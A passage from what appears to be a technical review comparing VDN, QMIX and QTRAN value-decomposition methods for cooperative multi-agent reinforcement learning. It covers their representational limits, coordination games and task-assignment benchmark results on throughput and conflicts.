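| A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

In the follow-up game, switching agent 1 from A to B adds 1 to the payoff if agent 2 plays A and 7 if agent 2 plays B. VDN has to use one number for both cases, and it learned 4.20, close to their average of 4. It still ranks both agents playing B highest, so they would play the game correctly. But it estimates the game's value at 6.51, less than the safe payoff of 7, so agent 1 never enters the game. QMIX learns the correct value, so agent 1 enters and the team earns 8.

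A mixing network built by hand shows how the hidden layer does this. Let each agent's individual value be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let

Q_team = (Q₁ + Q₂) + 6 · max(0, Q₁ + Q₂ − 1)

The second term adds 6 when both agents play B and is zero otherwise. The results are 0, 1, 1 and 8, as in the table, and all the weights are positive. When Rashid and colleagues removed the hidden layer from QMIX, leaving a weighted sum, it made nearly the same errors as VDN.

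In QMIX, an agent's effect can therefore vary in size but not in direction. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of QMIX, notes that each agent's ranking of its own actions is the same whichever actions the other agents take. If B beats A for agent 1 when agent 2 plays A, then A can't beat B when agent 2 plays B. QMIX therefore can't exactly represent a task where an agent's best action depends on what the others choose at the same moment. This is a concern when agents choose jobs from a shared list.

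### QTRAN learns the team's value without restrictions

QTRAN separates two jobs that VDN and QMIX give to the same function. One function estimates the team's Q-value as accurately as possible, and another tells the agents what to do. The second needs to agree with the first only about which joint action is best. Son and colleagues use three kinds of network:

- a joint network, Q_joint(s, a), which estimates the team's Q-value without having to be a sum or a monotonic function of the individual values
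- an individual network for each agent, giving Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)
- a state-value network, V(s), which supplies a correction that doesn't depend on the actions

The joint network takes the chosen joint action as an input and outputs one number, so unlike a central DQN, it doesn't need a separate output for every joint action.

Son and colleagues call the sum of the individual values the transformed joint value. Let ā be the greedy joint action, in which every agent takes the action with its highest individual value. The individual values satisfy IGM for Q_joint if two conditions hold:

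Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + V(s) − Q_joint(s, a) = 0 when a = ā

Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + V(s) − Q_joint(s, a) ≥ 0 for every other a

In effect, the sum plus the correction forms a ceiling over the team's Q-values. It touches them at the greedy joint action and is never below them anywhere else. The proof takes one line:

Q_joint(s, ā) = Σ Qᵢ(s, āᵢ) + V(s) ≥ Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + V(s) ≥ Q_joint(s, a)

The equality follows from the condition at ā. The middle step holds because ā maximizes every term of the sum, and the last step follows from the condition for other joint actions. Therefore, no joint action has a higher Q_joint than ā.

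These conditions cover every task for which suitable individual values exist. Multiplying all the individual values by a small positive number doesn't change any agent's favorite action, but it makes their sum vary less across joint actions. If the number is small enough and V(s) is adjusted accordingly, the ceiling is above the value of every joint action except the best. Son and colleagues introduced V(s) because agents often see only part of the state. If all agents see the full state, as in STAT, V(s) can be zero.

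The algorithm pursues these aims with three losses, which it adds together with adjustable weights:

L_td = ( Q_joint(s, a) − y )²

L_opt = ( Σ Qᵢ(s, āᵢ) + V(s) − Q_joint(s, ā) )²

L_nopt = ( min[ Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + V(s) − Q_joint(s, a), 0 ] )²

L_td trains the joint network on rewards, as in Q-learning. L_opt penalizes any difference between Q_joint and the sum of the individual values plus V at the greedy joint action. At other joint actions, L_nopt penalizes that sum only when it falls below Q_joint. The algorithm holds Q_joint fixed while applying L_opt and L_nopt, so these losses can change the individual values and V but not the estimate of the team's Q-value.

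QTRAN's guarantee is weaker in practice than in the proof. VDN and QMIX satisfy IGM by construction throughout training, but QTRAN only penalizes violations, so the agents' choices can disagree with Q_joint until the losses are close to zero. The target y also uses the agents' greedy joint action in the next state, because searching all joint actions would be too slow. If that joint action isn't the best one, the target is too low. Son and colleagues also let the joint network share layers with the individual ones and add up their outputs, which makes training more efficient but limits what the joint network can represent.

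#### QTRAN-base and QTRAN-alt

Son and colleagues call the method described so far QTRAN-base. They found its inequality too loose, because a very bad joint action can have a transformed value almost as high as the best one. A small error in learning can then change which action an agent prefers.

Their variant, QTRAN-alt, replaces the inequality with a stricter condition. Fix the actions of all agents except agent i, and look at the gap between the ceiling and Q_joint for each action agent i could take. The smallest of these gaps must be zero:

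min over aᵢ of [ Σ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ) + V(s) − Q_joint(s, a) ] = 0

For two agents, the ceiling must equal the payoff in at least one cell of every row and every column. Checking this requires the team's Q-value for each action an agent might have taken instead, so QTRAN-alt uses a joint network that outputs all of these values at once. In a test with two agents and 21 actions each, both versions found the best joint action. QTRAN-base gave all joint actions nearly the same transformed value, while QTRAN-alt separated good actions from bad ones more clearly.

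### A game that VDN and QMIX get wrong

Son and colleagues compared the methods on a game with two agents, three actions each and a single decision. These are the payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team earns the best result, 8, when both agents play A, but loses 12 when only one does. Both agents chose actions at random for 20,000 training steps, so the training data for every method included each joint action many times. The next table shows what each method learned.

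| Method | Agent 1's values for A, B, C | Agent 2's values for A, B, C | Learned team value of A, A | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | −2.29, −1.22, −0.73 | −3.14, −2.29, −2.41 | −5.42 | C, B | 0 |
| QMIX | −1.02, 0.11, 0.10 | −0.92, 0.00, 0.01 | −8.08 | B, C | 0 |
| QTRAN | 3.84, −2.06, −2.25 | 4.16, 2.29, 2.29 | 8.00 | A, A | 8 |

VDN fails because it scores each action by its average payoff. With a teammate who chooses at random, A averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 and B averages (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. Both agents therefore learn that A is their worst action.

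This failure depends on how often the teammate plays A. If the teammate plays A with probability p, A earns 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 on average and B earns −12p. A is better when p is above 0.375, but random choice gives 0.333, just below that threshold. Ordinary training would probably reinforce the mistake, because an agent that plays A less often lowers A's average payoff for its teammate.

QMIX fails because A is sometimes better than B and sometimes worse, and it can't represent that reversal. Its closest fit gives the same value to all five joint actions that include A. Their average payoff is (8 − 48)/5 = −8, very near the learned value of −8.08. QMIX estimates the values of the other four joint actions almost perfectly, but that doesn't help the team find the best joint action.

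QTRAN's joint network learned all nine payoffs to within 0.02. Its individual values add up to 8.00 for A, A, which is exactly the payoff. For A, B they add up to 6.13, although the payoff is −12. The inequality permits this because it doesn't limit how far the sum can exceed the payoff. The agents choose correctly, but the sum puts A, B only 1.87 below the best joint action when the real difference is 20. QTRAN-alt's condition would change little in this game, since Son and colleagues only had to lower agent 1's values for B and C slightly to meet it.

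They also tried 310 games of the same size with random payoffs between 0 and 1. QTRAN-base found the best joint action in all of them. VDN and QMIX both matched it in 114 games and both fell short by the same amount in 177. The two differed in only 19 games, with QMIX doing better in 14 and VDN in five. QMIX's extra flexibility therefore rarely changed the outcome for single decisions. It mattered in the two-step game because a wrong value for the second decision led to a wrong first decision.

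These tests measure what each method can represent when it has seen everything, not how well it learns a long task from limited experience. Papoudakis and colleagues give some evidence that the problem persists in ordinary benchmarks. They included a similar game in which the best joint action earns a reward of 11 and near misses can earn -30. At their best, VDN and QMIX averaged 7 per step, the reward for a safer joint action.

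### The first benchmark results

Each method did well in the experiments that introduced it. Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player tasks in small mazes, where it clearly beat both independent and central learners. Parameter sharing helped most in the Fetch task with a single narrow corridor, where VDN without sharing still produced a lazy agent.

Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX in battles from the video game StarCraft II, with three to nine agents each controlling one unit. Independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently. VDN did better, and QMIX matched or beat VDN on all six maps. QMIX's lead over VDN was largest on two maps with mixed unit types, where VDN did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy.

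QMIX's advantage over VDN in StarCraft may not carry over to STAT. When Rashid and colleagues stopped the mixing network from using the state, QMIX did about as well as VDN, or slightly better, on two maps with mixed units. Each StarCraft agent saw only its surroundings, so the state gave the mixing network information that the agents' own networks lacked. On a map with identical units, a weighted sum was sometimes enough, without nonlinear mixing. STAT's agents are identical and already see the whole state, so QMIX probably benefits less there from both nonlinear mixing and access to the state.

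Son and colleagues tested QTRAN on tasks that heavily penalized coordination failures. In one task, a team of two or four predators chased prey on a grid. The team earned a reward of 1 when at least two predators caught the prey together and lost up to 1.5 when only one did. With a small penalty, all the methods learned to hunt. With four predators and larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN did better overall, but with four predators and the largest penalty, QTRAN-base never reached a positive score in ten million steps, while QTRAN-alt was still improving.

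### How the methods ranked later

More flexible methods didn't always do better in later comparisons. Papoudakis and colleagues tested VDN and QMIX, but not QTRAN, on 25 tasks, and the two performed similarly on most. QMIX did better in some navigation and pursuit tasks, scoring 31 against VDN's 25 in a game of tag. In a foraging task with four agents on a large grid, VDN collected 38 per cent of the available reward and QMIX 15 per cent. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that QMIX's extra flexibility is a disadvantage when the task doesn't need it. Both methods learned almost nothing in a warehouse simulation where rewards were rare.

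QTRAN has the broadest guarantee of the three but has performed poorly in later tests. In *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that it did badly on almost all the StarCraft maps they tried, which they attributed to its reliance on penalties to enforce the conditions. VDN and QMIX did adequately on some of the easier maps and failed on the hardest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VDN as simple and stable but limited, and QTRAN as more expressive but harder to optimize.

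QPLEX, a later method, avoids this trade-off in theory. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that VDN can represent some of the value functions that satisfy IGM, QMIX can represent more, and QPLEX, whose structure enforces IGM, can represent all of them. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) found QPLEX generally better than QMIX. QMIX was mediocre on most tasks but among the best on several with image inputs. QPLEX still failed on some of the hardest tasks, so it didn't always learn the right values even though it could represent them.

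*Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) compares five algorithms trained on grid puzzles where one agent has to block a laser so that another can pass. VDN, the simplest method, ranked first and QMIX last on all five sets of puzzles. However, the teams very rarely solved a puzzle. By the end of training, at most 1.88 per cent of runs contained the kind of cooperation that a solution required. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how many individual agents reached an exit, and provides little evidence about which method coordinates best.

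The papers that introduced these methods contain little about what happens as a team grows. Sunehag and colleagues tested only pairs of agents and left larger teams to future work, although they expected both independent and central learning to become harder as teams grow. Rashid and colleagues also planned tests with more units. *PairVDN* (2025) later compared VDN and QMIX on a task called Box Jump. They performed similarly with eight agents, but with sixteen QMIX became unstable and VDN held up better. Cardei and colleagues compared all three methods on task assignment, with teams of up to nine.

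## Can these methods learn that two agents should not take the same task?

The smallest problem in which agents can clash has two agents, two equally good tasks and a single decision. The team's payoff is the number of different tasks it takes on:

| | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes A** | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 takes B** | 2 | 1 |

The better task for one agent depends entirely on which task the other takes, and individual values can't represent that dependence. But the agents can avoid taking the same task without valuing every joint action correctly. They only have to settle on one of the two conflict-free assignments, and whether they do depends largely on the experience they learn from.

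### The XOR and permutation games

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem as the XOR game, which gives a reward of 1 if the two agents choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Adding 1 to every reward gives the table above and doesn't change which joint actions are best, so the paper's results also apply to the two tasks.

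Their version for larger teams, the permutation game, has n agents with n actions each and gives a reward of 1 only if every agent chooses a different action. Four agents have 4⁴ = 256 joint actions, of which 4! = 24 earn the reward. This is harsher than STAT because a single clash loses the team the whole reward.

Fu and colleagues proved that no value decomposition satisfying IGM, the condition that the agents' separately best actions form the team's best joint action, can represent the XOR payoff. The proof has two cases:

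- Suppose at least one agent values the two tasks differently, for example agent 1 values A above B. IGM then rules out B for agent 1 in any best joint action. But agent 1 taking B while agent 2 takes A is one of the two best joint actions.
- Suppose both agents value the two tasks equally. Every joint action then consists of individually best actions, so IGM makes all four equally good. But two of them are clashes, which pay less.

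The proof also applies to QPLEX, because QPLEX can represent only value functions that satisfy IGM, and the XOR payoff does not. QTRAN's joint network can learn all four payoffs, but its agents choose actions by their individual values, which can't satisfy IGM for this payoff.

Fu and colleagues checked the result by fitting VDN, QMIX and QPLEX directly to the payoff table, giving every joint action equal weight. None of the methods reduced the average error over six random seeds to zero.

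### What VDN learns depends on the data

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived exactly what VDN learns from a fixed set of data in which the agents chose independently. For a single decision with payoff r, agent i's value for action aᵢ is

Qᵢ(aᵢ) = E[r | aᵢ] − ((n − 1)/n) E[r] + wᵢ

The first term is the average payoff when agent i takes that action. E[r] is the average payoff over all the data, and the constants wᵢ add up to zero across agents. Only the first term differs between an agent's actions, so it determines which action the agent chooses.

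If both agents choose at random, each task has an average payoff of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for each agent. VDN's individual values therefore tie, and it estimates a value of 1.5 for all four joint actions. The agents then clash half the time if they break ties at random, and every time if both take the first task on the list.

QMIX doesn't have to tie on the same data. A monotonic function fits the table best by giving one joint action its true payoff and the other three their average. In one such fit, agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B, and the team value is 2 for that assignment and 1.33 for the rest. In another, both agents prefer A, and the team value is 1 when both take B and 1.67 for the rest. The two fits have equal error, but only the first leads the agents to take different tasks. Which of these fits QMIX can reach depends on the shape of its mixing network.

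Now suppose the agents already have a convention that agent 1 takes A and agent 2 takes B, and each departs from it independently with probability d. If agent 1 takes A, it earns the team 2 unless agent 2 departs, for an average of 2(1 − d) + d = 2 − d. If it takes B, the average is 2d + (1 − d) = 1 + d. The difference is

Q₁(A) − Q₁(B) = (2 − d) − (1 + d) = 1 − 2d

Agent 2 prefers B by the same amount, so both agents keep to the convention as long as d is below one half. An agent that explores by choosing one of the two tasks at random with probability ε departs with probability ε/2. Its preference is then 1 − ε, so the agents keep to the convention at any exploration rate below 100 per cent.

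The next table compares VDN's estimates for random choice and for a convention with d = 0.1.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoff | Estimate, random choice | Share of convention data | Estimate, convention data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 1.5 | 81% | 1.98 |
| A, A | 1 | 1.5 | 9% | 1.18 |
| B, B | 1 | 1.5 | 9% | 1.18 |
| B, A | 2 | 1.5 | 1% | 0.38 |

With the convention, VDN estimates the value of the swapped assignment at 0.38, far below its true value of 2. This error gives each agent a clear preference. As d approaches zero, the estimate also falls to zero, but the agents still choose correctly.

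Fu and colleagues saw this pattern when they reran the XOR game and let the agents gather their own data while exploring. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX each learned a value of about 1 for one of the two winning joint actions. Over the whole payoff table, VDN's and QMIX's errors grew during training, while QPLEX's kept shrinking but never reached zero. So a method's failure to represent the whole payoff table is poor evidence that its agents will clash.

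#### How a convention can start

A single exploratory action can create a convention. Suppose both agents value A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, so both choose A and the team earns 1. VDN's sum of the two values already equals this reward, so it makes no correction, and without exploration the agents would keep choosing the same task. Now suppose agent 1 explores B while agent 2 takes A. The team earns 2, but the sum of the values is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, VDN raises both values by 0.22. Agent 1 now values B at 0.62 and A at 0.5, while agent 2 values A at 0.72 and B at 0.4. From then on they choose different tasks.

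Old data can undo a convention because deep Q-learning methods usually train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If half the buffer comes from a period when agent 1 took A and the other half from a period when it took B, the two tasks are interchangeable in the data. VDN then gives them equal values again, even though the agents rarely clashed in either period.

Longer tasks add another difficulty because each learning target includes an estimate of the team's future reward. Wang and colleagues found that learning a sum of individual values from fixed data can then make those values diverge without limit. Training on data from the agents' current policies lets the values converge if they start close enough to the optimal ones.

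VDN's errors can also distort earlier decisions, as they did in the two-step game from the first QMIX experiments. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) reports the same failure with a fixed dataset that covered all possibilities equally. In task assignment, such data could make VDN undervalue moments when two agents are free at the same time. In the small game, its estimate for such a moment would be 1.5 instead of 2.

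### QTRAN and equally good assignments

QTRAN isn't free to undervalue the swapped assignment as VDN does, because its ceiling (the individual values plus the correction V) can't be below the team's Q-value for any joint action. Suppose the greedy joint action is for agent 1 to take A and agent 2 to take B. The conditions for the two conflict-free assignments are

Q₁(A) + Q₂(B) + V = 2

Q₁(B) + Q₂(A) + V ≥ 2

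Because each agent's greedy action has its highest value, Q₁(B) can't exceed Q₁(A) and Q₂(A) can't exceed Q₂(B). The second sum therefore can't exceed the first, so it must also be exactly 2. This is possible only if

Q₁(A) = Q₁(B) and Q₂(A) = Q₂(B)

Both agents must value the two tasks equally. The ceiling is then 2 for all four joint actions, including the clashes. This satisfies the inequality because a clash is worth only 1. The tie also satisfies QTRAN-alt's stricter condition. QTRAN can therefore learn the right team values and still give its agents no reason to choose different tasks.

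If both agents break the tie by taking A, the greedy joint action is a clash. The condition fails for that joint action because the ceiling is 2 and the payoff is 1. Training then lowers both agents' values for A. If the agents' values are alike, both may switch to B and clash again.

The argument extends to larger teams. If several joint assignments are equally good, each agent must give the same value to every task it takes in any of them. This matters most at the first decision in STAT, where all agents start at the same point and move at the same speed, so swapping two agents' tasks leaves the return unchanged. If the best plan starts with five different tasks for five agents, there are 5! = 120 equally good ways to assign them, and with nine agents and nine tasks there are 362,880. Later in the episode the agents are in different places, so exact ties should be rare.

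Son and colleagues did not claim to cover this case. Their proof that suitable individual values exist assumes that one joint action is strictly better than all the others. Most of their tests meet that assumption. In the 310 games with random payoffs, for example, two joint actions would almost never tie for best.

One of their experiments does include ties. In a resource-allocation task, ten agents each choose a level of use from 0 to 9, and the reward depends only on the team's total. In one version all agents' units count equally, so many combinations of choices give the same total. Both forms of QTRAN earned much more than VDN and QMIX. However, ties may be less harmful there than in STAT, because an agent that is one level off changes the total only slightly, while a clash in STAT makes an agent lose its turn.

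Limited data also makes a tie less likely. QTRAN checks its inequality only for joint actions in its training samples. Suppose two free agents have settled on different tasks out of twelve and each explores 5 per cent of the time. They swap tasks only when both explore at once and each picks the other's task, which happens about once in 58,000 decisions. The agents may therefore keep a preference that the exact conditions forbid. Swaps are much more common early in training, when the agents explore more.

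Tied values may cause conflicts under QTRAN, but nobody appears to have tested this in STAT. Researchers could test it by moving the agents' starting points slightly apart, which would break the exact ties without changing the task much.

### Telling identical agents apart

A convention such as "agent 1 takes A" works only if the agents can tell which of them is agent 1. If they share one policy and receive the same input, both choose A with the same probability α. In the XOR game, Fu and colleagues calculate the average payoff as

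α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α)

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when α = 0.5, half of what two coordinated agents earn. In the game with two tasks, the corresponding maximum is 1.5 out of 2.

In the permutation game, the best shared policy without agent numbers chooses uniformly at random and wins with probability n!/nⁿ, where n is the number of agents. That is 9.4 per cent for four agents and 0.09 per cent for nine. The result is much milder when measured by the number of distinct tasks started, because four agents choosing at random among four tasks still start 2.73 of them on average.

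Agents can avoid this limit if each has its own policy network, or if they share one that also takes the agent's number as input. Fu and colleagues proved that separate policies can learn an optimal solution to the XOR game when trained by policy gradient, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions to raise the return. In their experiments with four players, separate policies always settled on one of the 24 winning assignments.

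They also tested a longer version of the problem called Bridge. Two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one has to step aside. Each agent sees the situation from its own side, and the two views are mirror images. Over three runs, the average rewards were:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Separate policies | −0.48 |
| Shared policy with agent number | −0.48 |
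| Shared policy without agent number | −0.64 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 |

The best possible reward is −0.48. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure of QMIX and QPLEX to the limits of value decomposition. The two methods may also have failed because their agents had no input that distinguished one from another, since the paper describes adding agent numbers to the input only for the policy-gradient method. The result is therefore weaker evidence about value decomposition than the proof for the XOR game.

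Giving each agent its own network becomes less attractive as the team grows, because there are more parameters to train and each network learns from less data. On a StarCraft map with ten allied units, a shared policy that was given each agent's identifying number won 97 per cent of battles, compared with 87 per cent for a shared policy without the numbers and 78 per cent for separate networks. With five allied units against six enemies, the shared policy won 89 per cent with the numbers and 35 per cent without them, while separate networks won 44 per cent.

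### When a second agent's work is redundant

Two agents can also duplicate work without choosing the same task, for example by repairing two machines when the team needs only one. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in simulated maintenance systems. It first analyzes a small game in which two components have failed and each agent either repairs its own component or does nothing. Both components have to work if the system is in series, but only one has to work if it is in parallel.

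Suppose the repairs cost 5 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, and a system failure costs 100:

| | Parallel system | Series system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent repairs | −100 | −100 |
| Only agent 1 repairs | −5 | −105 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | −3 | −103 |
| Both agents repair | −8 | −8 |

Bhustali and colleagues proved that if VDN gives every joint action equal weight, agent i prefers to repair by

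c_f / 2 − cᵢ

where c_f is the cost of failure and cᵢ is the cost of its repair. In the example, the preferences are 45 and 47. The formula is the same for both systems, so both agents repair in each. That is the best choice in the series system, but in the parallel system the team pays 8 instead of 3.

They also proved that QMIX can't represent the parallel system's payoffs, because repairing is worthwhile for one agent only if the other doesn't repair. They concluded that it can't represent the best joint action either, but their proof doesn't establish this. QMIX could assign a higher value to doing nothing than to repairing for agent 1, and the reverse for agent 2, which would lead to the best joint action.

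As with the two tasks, the result for VDN depends on the data. Suppose agent 2 usually repairs its component but fails to with probability d. Agent 1's advantage from repairing as well is then 100d − 5. Agent 1 learns to do nothing only if d is below 0.05, whereas the convention for tasks A and B held for any d below 0.5. Exploration makes duplicated work look useful here because the second repair protects against a failure that carries a large penalty. In STAT an unclaimed task just waits for another agent, so agents have less reason to duplicate work.

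#### Four components and four agents

Bhustali and colleagues then trained agents on longer maintenance problems with four components, each managed by one agent. At every timestep, an agent can do nothing, inspect its component or repair it. Components deteriorate at random from undamaged to badly damaged to failed, and inspections sometimes give the wrong result. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, inspections between 3 and 8, and sending out a crew adds a fixed charge. The team also pays a risk cost that rises with the probability that the whole system fails.

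The system works as long as at least k of the four components work, so it has no redundancy when k = 4 and needs only one working component when k = 1. The problem is small enough for a central planning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy, which gave the researchers a reference cost for each k.

They trained nine methods ten times each and compared the best policy from each method with the reference. In seven of the nine, the agents choose their actions separately. The table gives the percentage by which the learned policies' costs exceeded the reference cost. The averages for k = 3 and k = 2 are calculated from the published costs.

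| Components that must work | Reference cost | VDN | QMIX | Average of seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.5 | −0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 7.5% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | 15.4% | 12.5% | 10.3% |

The average gap rises from 0.3 per cent with no redundancy to 10.3 per cent with the most redundancy. VDN and QMIX are among the best methods when every component has to work, but among the worst when only one has to. VDN's small negative gap is within the sampling error.

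The percentages rise partly because the reference cost falls. In absolute terms, the average extra cost is 2.0, 6.6, 7.8 and 5.2 as redundancy increases, with the highest when two components must work. Choosing separately still clearly raises the cost in the most redundant system, where the best method in which agents choose separately was 6.3 per cent above the reference, while a central DQN came within 0.8 per cent of it.

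In that system, the reference policy maintains components 1 and 2, which are the cheapest to repair, and lets the other two fail. Most of the methods in which agents choose separately also learned to leave components 3 and 4 alone, but they coordinated the work on the first two less well. In the best of these policies, agents 1 and 2 each made a repair every five timesteps, with their repairs three timesteps apart, although neither could observe the time. Other policies repaired too often, inspected at the wrong times or accepted too much risk. All of these policies cost less than the best fixed schedule of inspections and repairs, which cost 39 per cent more than the reference policy.

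Hidden information explains some of the gap, because most of the agents had only the likely condition of their own component. But one of the seven methods gave every agent information about all four components, and its gap still rose from 0.3 to 6.8 per cent. This makes the result more relevant to STAT, where no part of the state is hidden.

These experiments varied how much of the work was redundant while keeping the team at four agents, so the rise to 10.3 per cent doesn't measure the effect of adding agents alone. Bhustali and colleagues also tested systems with two and three components, and the gaps grew with redundancy at both sizes. Adding a component and its agent while k stays the same would increase both team size and redundancy.

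## Which of the three turned extra agents into finished tasks?

VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all finished their tasks faster in STAT when the team grew. VDN and QMIX performed about equally well. QTRAN wasted more of its choices, which slowed it on a small map but made almost no difference on a large one.

The table shows the results Cardei and colleagues report for the three methods. The smaller comparison has 12 tasks on a map of 10 by 6 units, and the larger has 25 tasks on a map of 50 by 30 units. The ± signs mark 95 per cent confidence intervals over five training runs.

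| Team | Method | Return | Throughput | Conflicts per task | Forced idling per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 12 tasks | VDN | 499.1 ± 2.6 | 0.361 ± 0.006 | 0.177 ± 0.042 | 0.173 |
| | QMIX | 502.1 ± 3.7 | 0.369 ± 0.015 | 0.154 ± 0.040 | 0.154 |
| | QTRAN | 495.9 ± 3.4 | 0.353 ± 0.010 | 0.208 ± 0.034 | 0.243 |
| 5 agents, 12 tasks | VDN | 501.3 ± 3.2 | 0.540 ± 0.014 | 0.246 ± 0.043 | 0.249 |
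| | QMIX | 500.1 ± 2.2 | 0.531 ± 0.015 | 0.265 ± 0.038 | 0.284 |
| | QTRAN | 492.7 ± 1.8 | 0.503 ± 0.009 | 0.423 ± 0.059 | 0.414 |
| 5 agents, 25 tasks | VDN | 866.9 ± 26.3 | 0.175 ± 0.006 | 0.122 ± 0.016 | 0.148 |
| | QMIX | 856.1 ± 17.1 | 0.174 ± 0.003 | 0.128 ± 0.017 | 0.178 |
| | QTRAN | 853.2 ± 16.9 | 0.173 ± 0.002 | 0.181 ± 0.009 | 0.256 |
| 9 agents, 25 tasks | VDN | 909.1 ± 21.1 | 0.268 ± 0.006 | 0.267 ± 0.016 | 0.360 |
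| | QMIX | 902.6 ± 23.6 | 0.262 ± 0.005 | 0.267 ± 0.038 | 0.365 |
| | QTRAN | 888.7 ± 25.6 | 0.265 ± 0.009 | 0.336 ± 0.025 | 0.470 |

The last column gives the share of individual choices that made an agent lose its turn. With five agents on the small map, about a quarter of VDN's choices did so, compared with two fifths of QTRAN's.

### What each added agent contributed

If added agents were as productive as the original ones, throughput would grow by a factor of 1.67 from three agents to five and 1.8 from five to nine. On the small map, throughput from three agents to five grew by a factor of 1.50 with VDN, 1.44 with QMIX and 1.42 with QTRAN. Each added agent therefore contributed about 75 per cent as much as an original one under VDN, and about 65 per cent under QMIX and QTRAN. VDN's episodes shortened from 33 timesteps to 22, and QTRAN's from 34 to 24.

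QMIX's growth factor makes it look weaker than it was. With three agents, QMIX had the highest throughput of the three methods, so it needed a higher throughput with five agents to show the same growth. With five agents, VDN and QMIX finished within half a timestep of each other.

On the large map, the three methods performed almost identically. Throughput grew by a factor of 1.53 with VDN, 1.51 with QMIX and 1.53 with QTRAN, so an added agent contributed about 65 per cent as much as an original one with each method. Episodes shortened from about 143 timesteps to about 95.

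Return followed throughput only on the large map, where return rose by 42 points for VDN, 47 for QMIX and 36 for QTRAN. On the small map, return rose by 2 points for VDN and fell by 2 for QMIX and 3 for QTRAN. Every agent incurs a penalty at each timestep, so a larger team can finish sooner without reducing its total penalty.

### Which differences the tests support

Cardei and colleagues tested each method's changes with Welch's t-test, which compares the difference between two means with the variation among training runs. They also applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run several tests together.

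On the small map, throughput and forced idling rise significantly for all three methods, but return does not change significantly for any of them. Conflicts per opportunity rise significantly for QMIX and QTRAN but not for VDN. On the large map, return, throughput, conflicts and forced idling all rise significantly for all three methods.

On the small map, VDN's conflicts per task still rose by 39 per cent and its rise in forced idling did pass the test, so the result doesn't mean that its agents avoided extra clashes. It also doesn't show that VDN's conflicts rose less than QMIX's, because each test compares a method only with itself at another team size.

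The published means and intervals allow a rough test of whether one method's change differs from another's. On the small map, VDN's throughput grew by a larger factor than QTRAN's (p ≈ 0.01), and QTRAN's conflicts per task rose by more than those of VDN (p < 0.001) or QMIX (p ≈ 0.005). The differences between VDN and QMIX are too small to distinguish from noise. On the large map, no method's throughput or conflicts grew clearly more than another's.

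The same calculation at a fixed team size shows that QTRAN had more conflicts per task than VDN and QMIX in every setting except the one with three agents, where its difference from VDN is within the noise. VDN and QMIX are indistinguishable on this measure in all four settings.

QTRAN's return was also clearly lower than the others' with five agents on the small map, 8.6 points below VDN's. Most of that gap comes from the penalties that five agents incur by taking about 1.6 timesteps longer. On the large map, the differences in return among the three methods are within the noise at both team sizes.

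### Why QTRAN could clash more without falling behind

With nine agents, QTRAN lost a turn on 47 per cent of its choices and VDN on 36 per cent, but their throughput was almost the same because agents on the large map spent very little of their time choosing.

At those rates, QTRAN lost about 22 turns while finishing 25 tasks, and VDN lost about 14. Nine agents working for about 94 timesteps have roughly 850 turns in total, so QTRAN lost about 2.6 per cent of the team's time and VDN about 1.7 per cent. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either method's throughput.

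On the small map with five agents, QTRAN lost only about 8.5 turns (7.1 per cent) and VDN about 4 (3.6 per cent), out of fewer than 120. A task there took about nine turns of an agent's time, including travel, compared with more than 30 on the large map, so each lost turn was a much larger share of the time needed for a task.

Clashes explain only part of QTRAN's slower growth on the small map. The share it lost to clashes rose from 3.8 to 7.1 per cent when the team grew, while VDN's rose from 2.5 to 3.6 per cent. If nothing else had differed, QTRAN's growth factor would have been about 2 per cent below VDN's, but it was about 5 per cent below. QTRAN's agents may also have chosen tasks that required longer trips, or left a distant task until the end. Throughput and conflict counts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

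Some of the lost turns may also have made no difference, because agents that clashed over the last open task had nothing else to do.

### How reliable the ranking is

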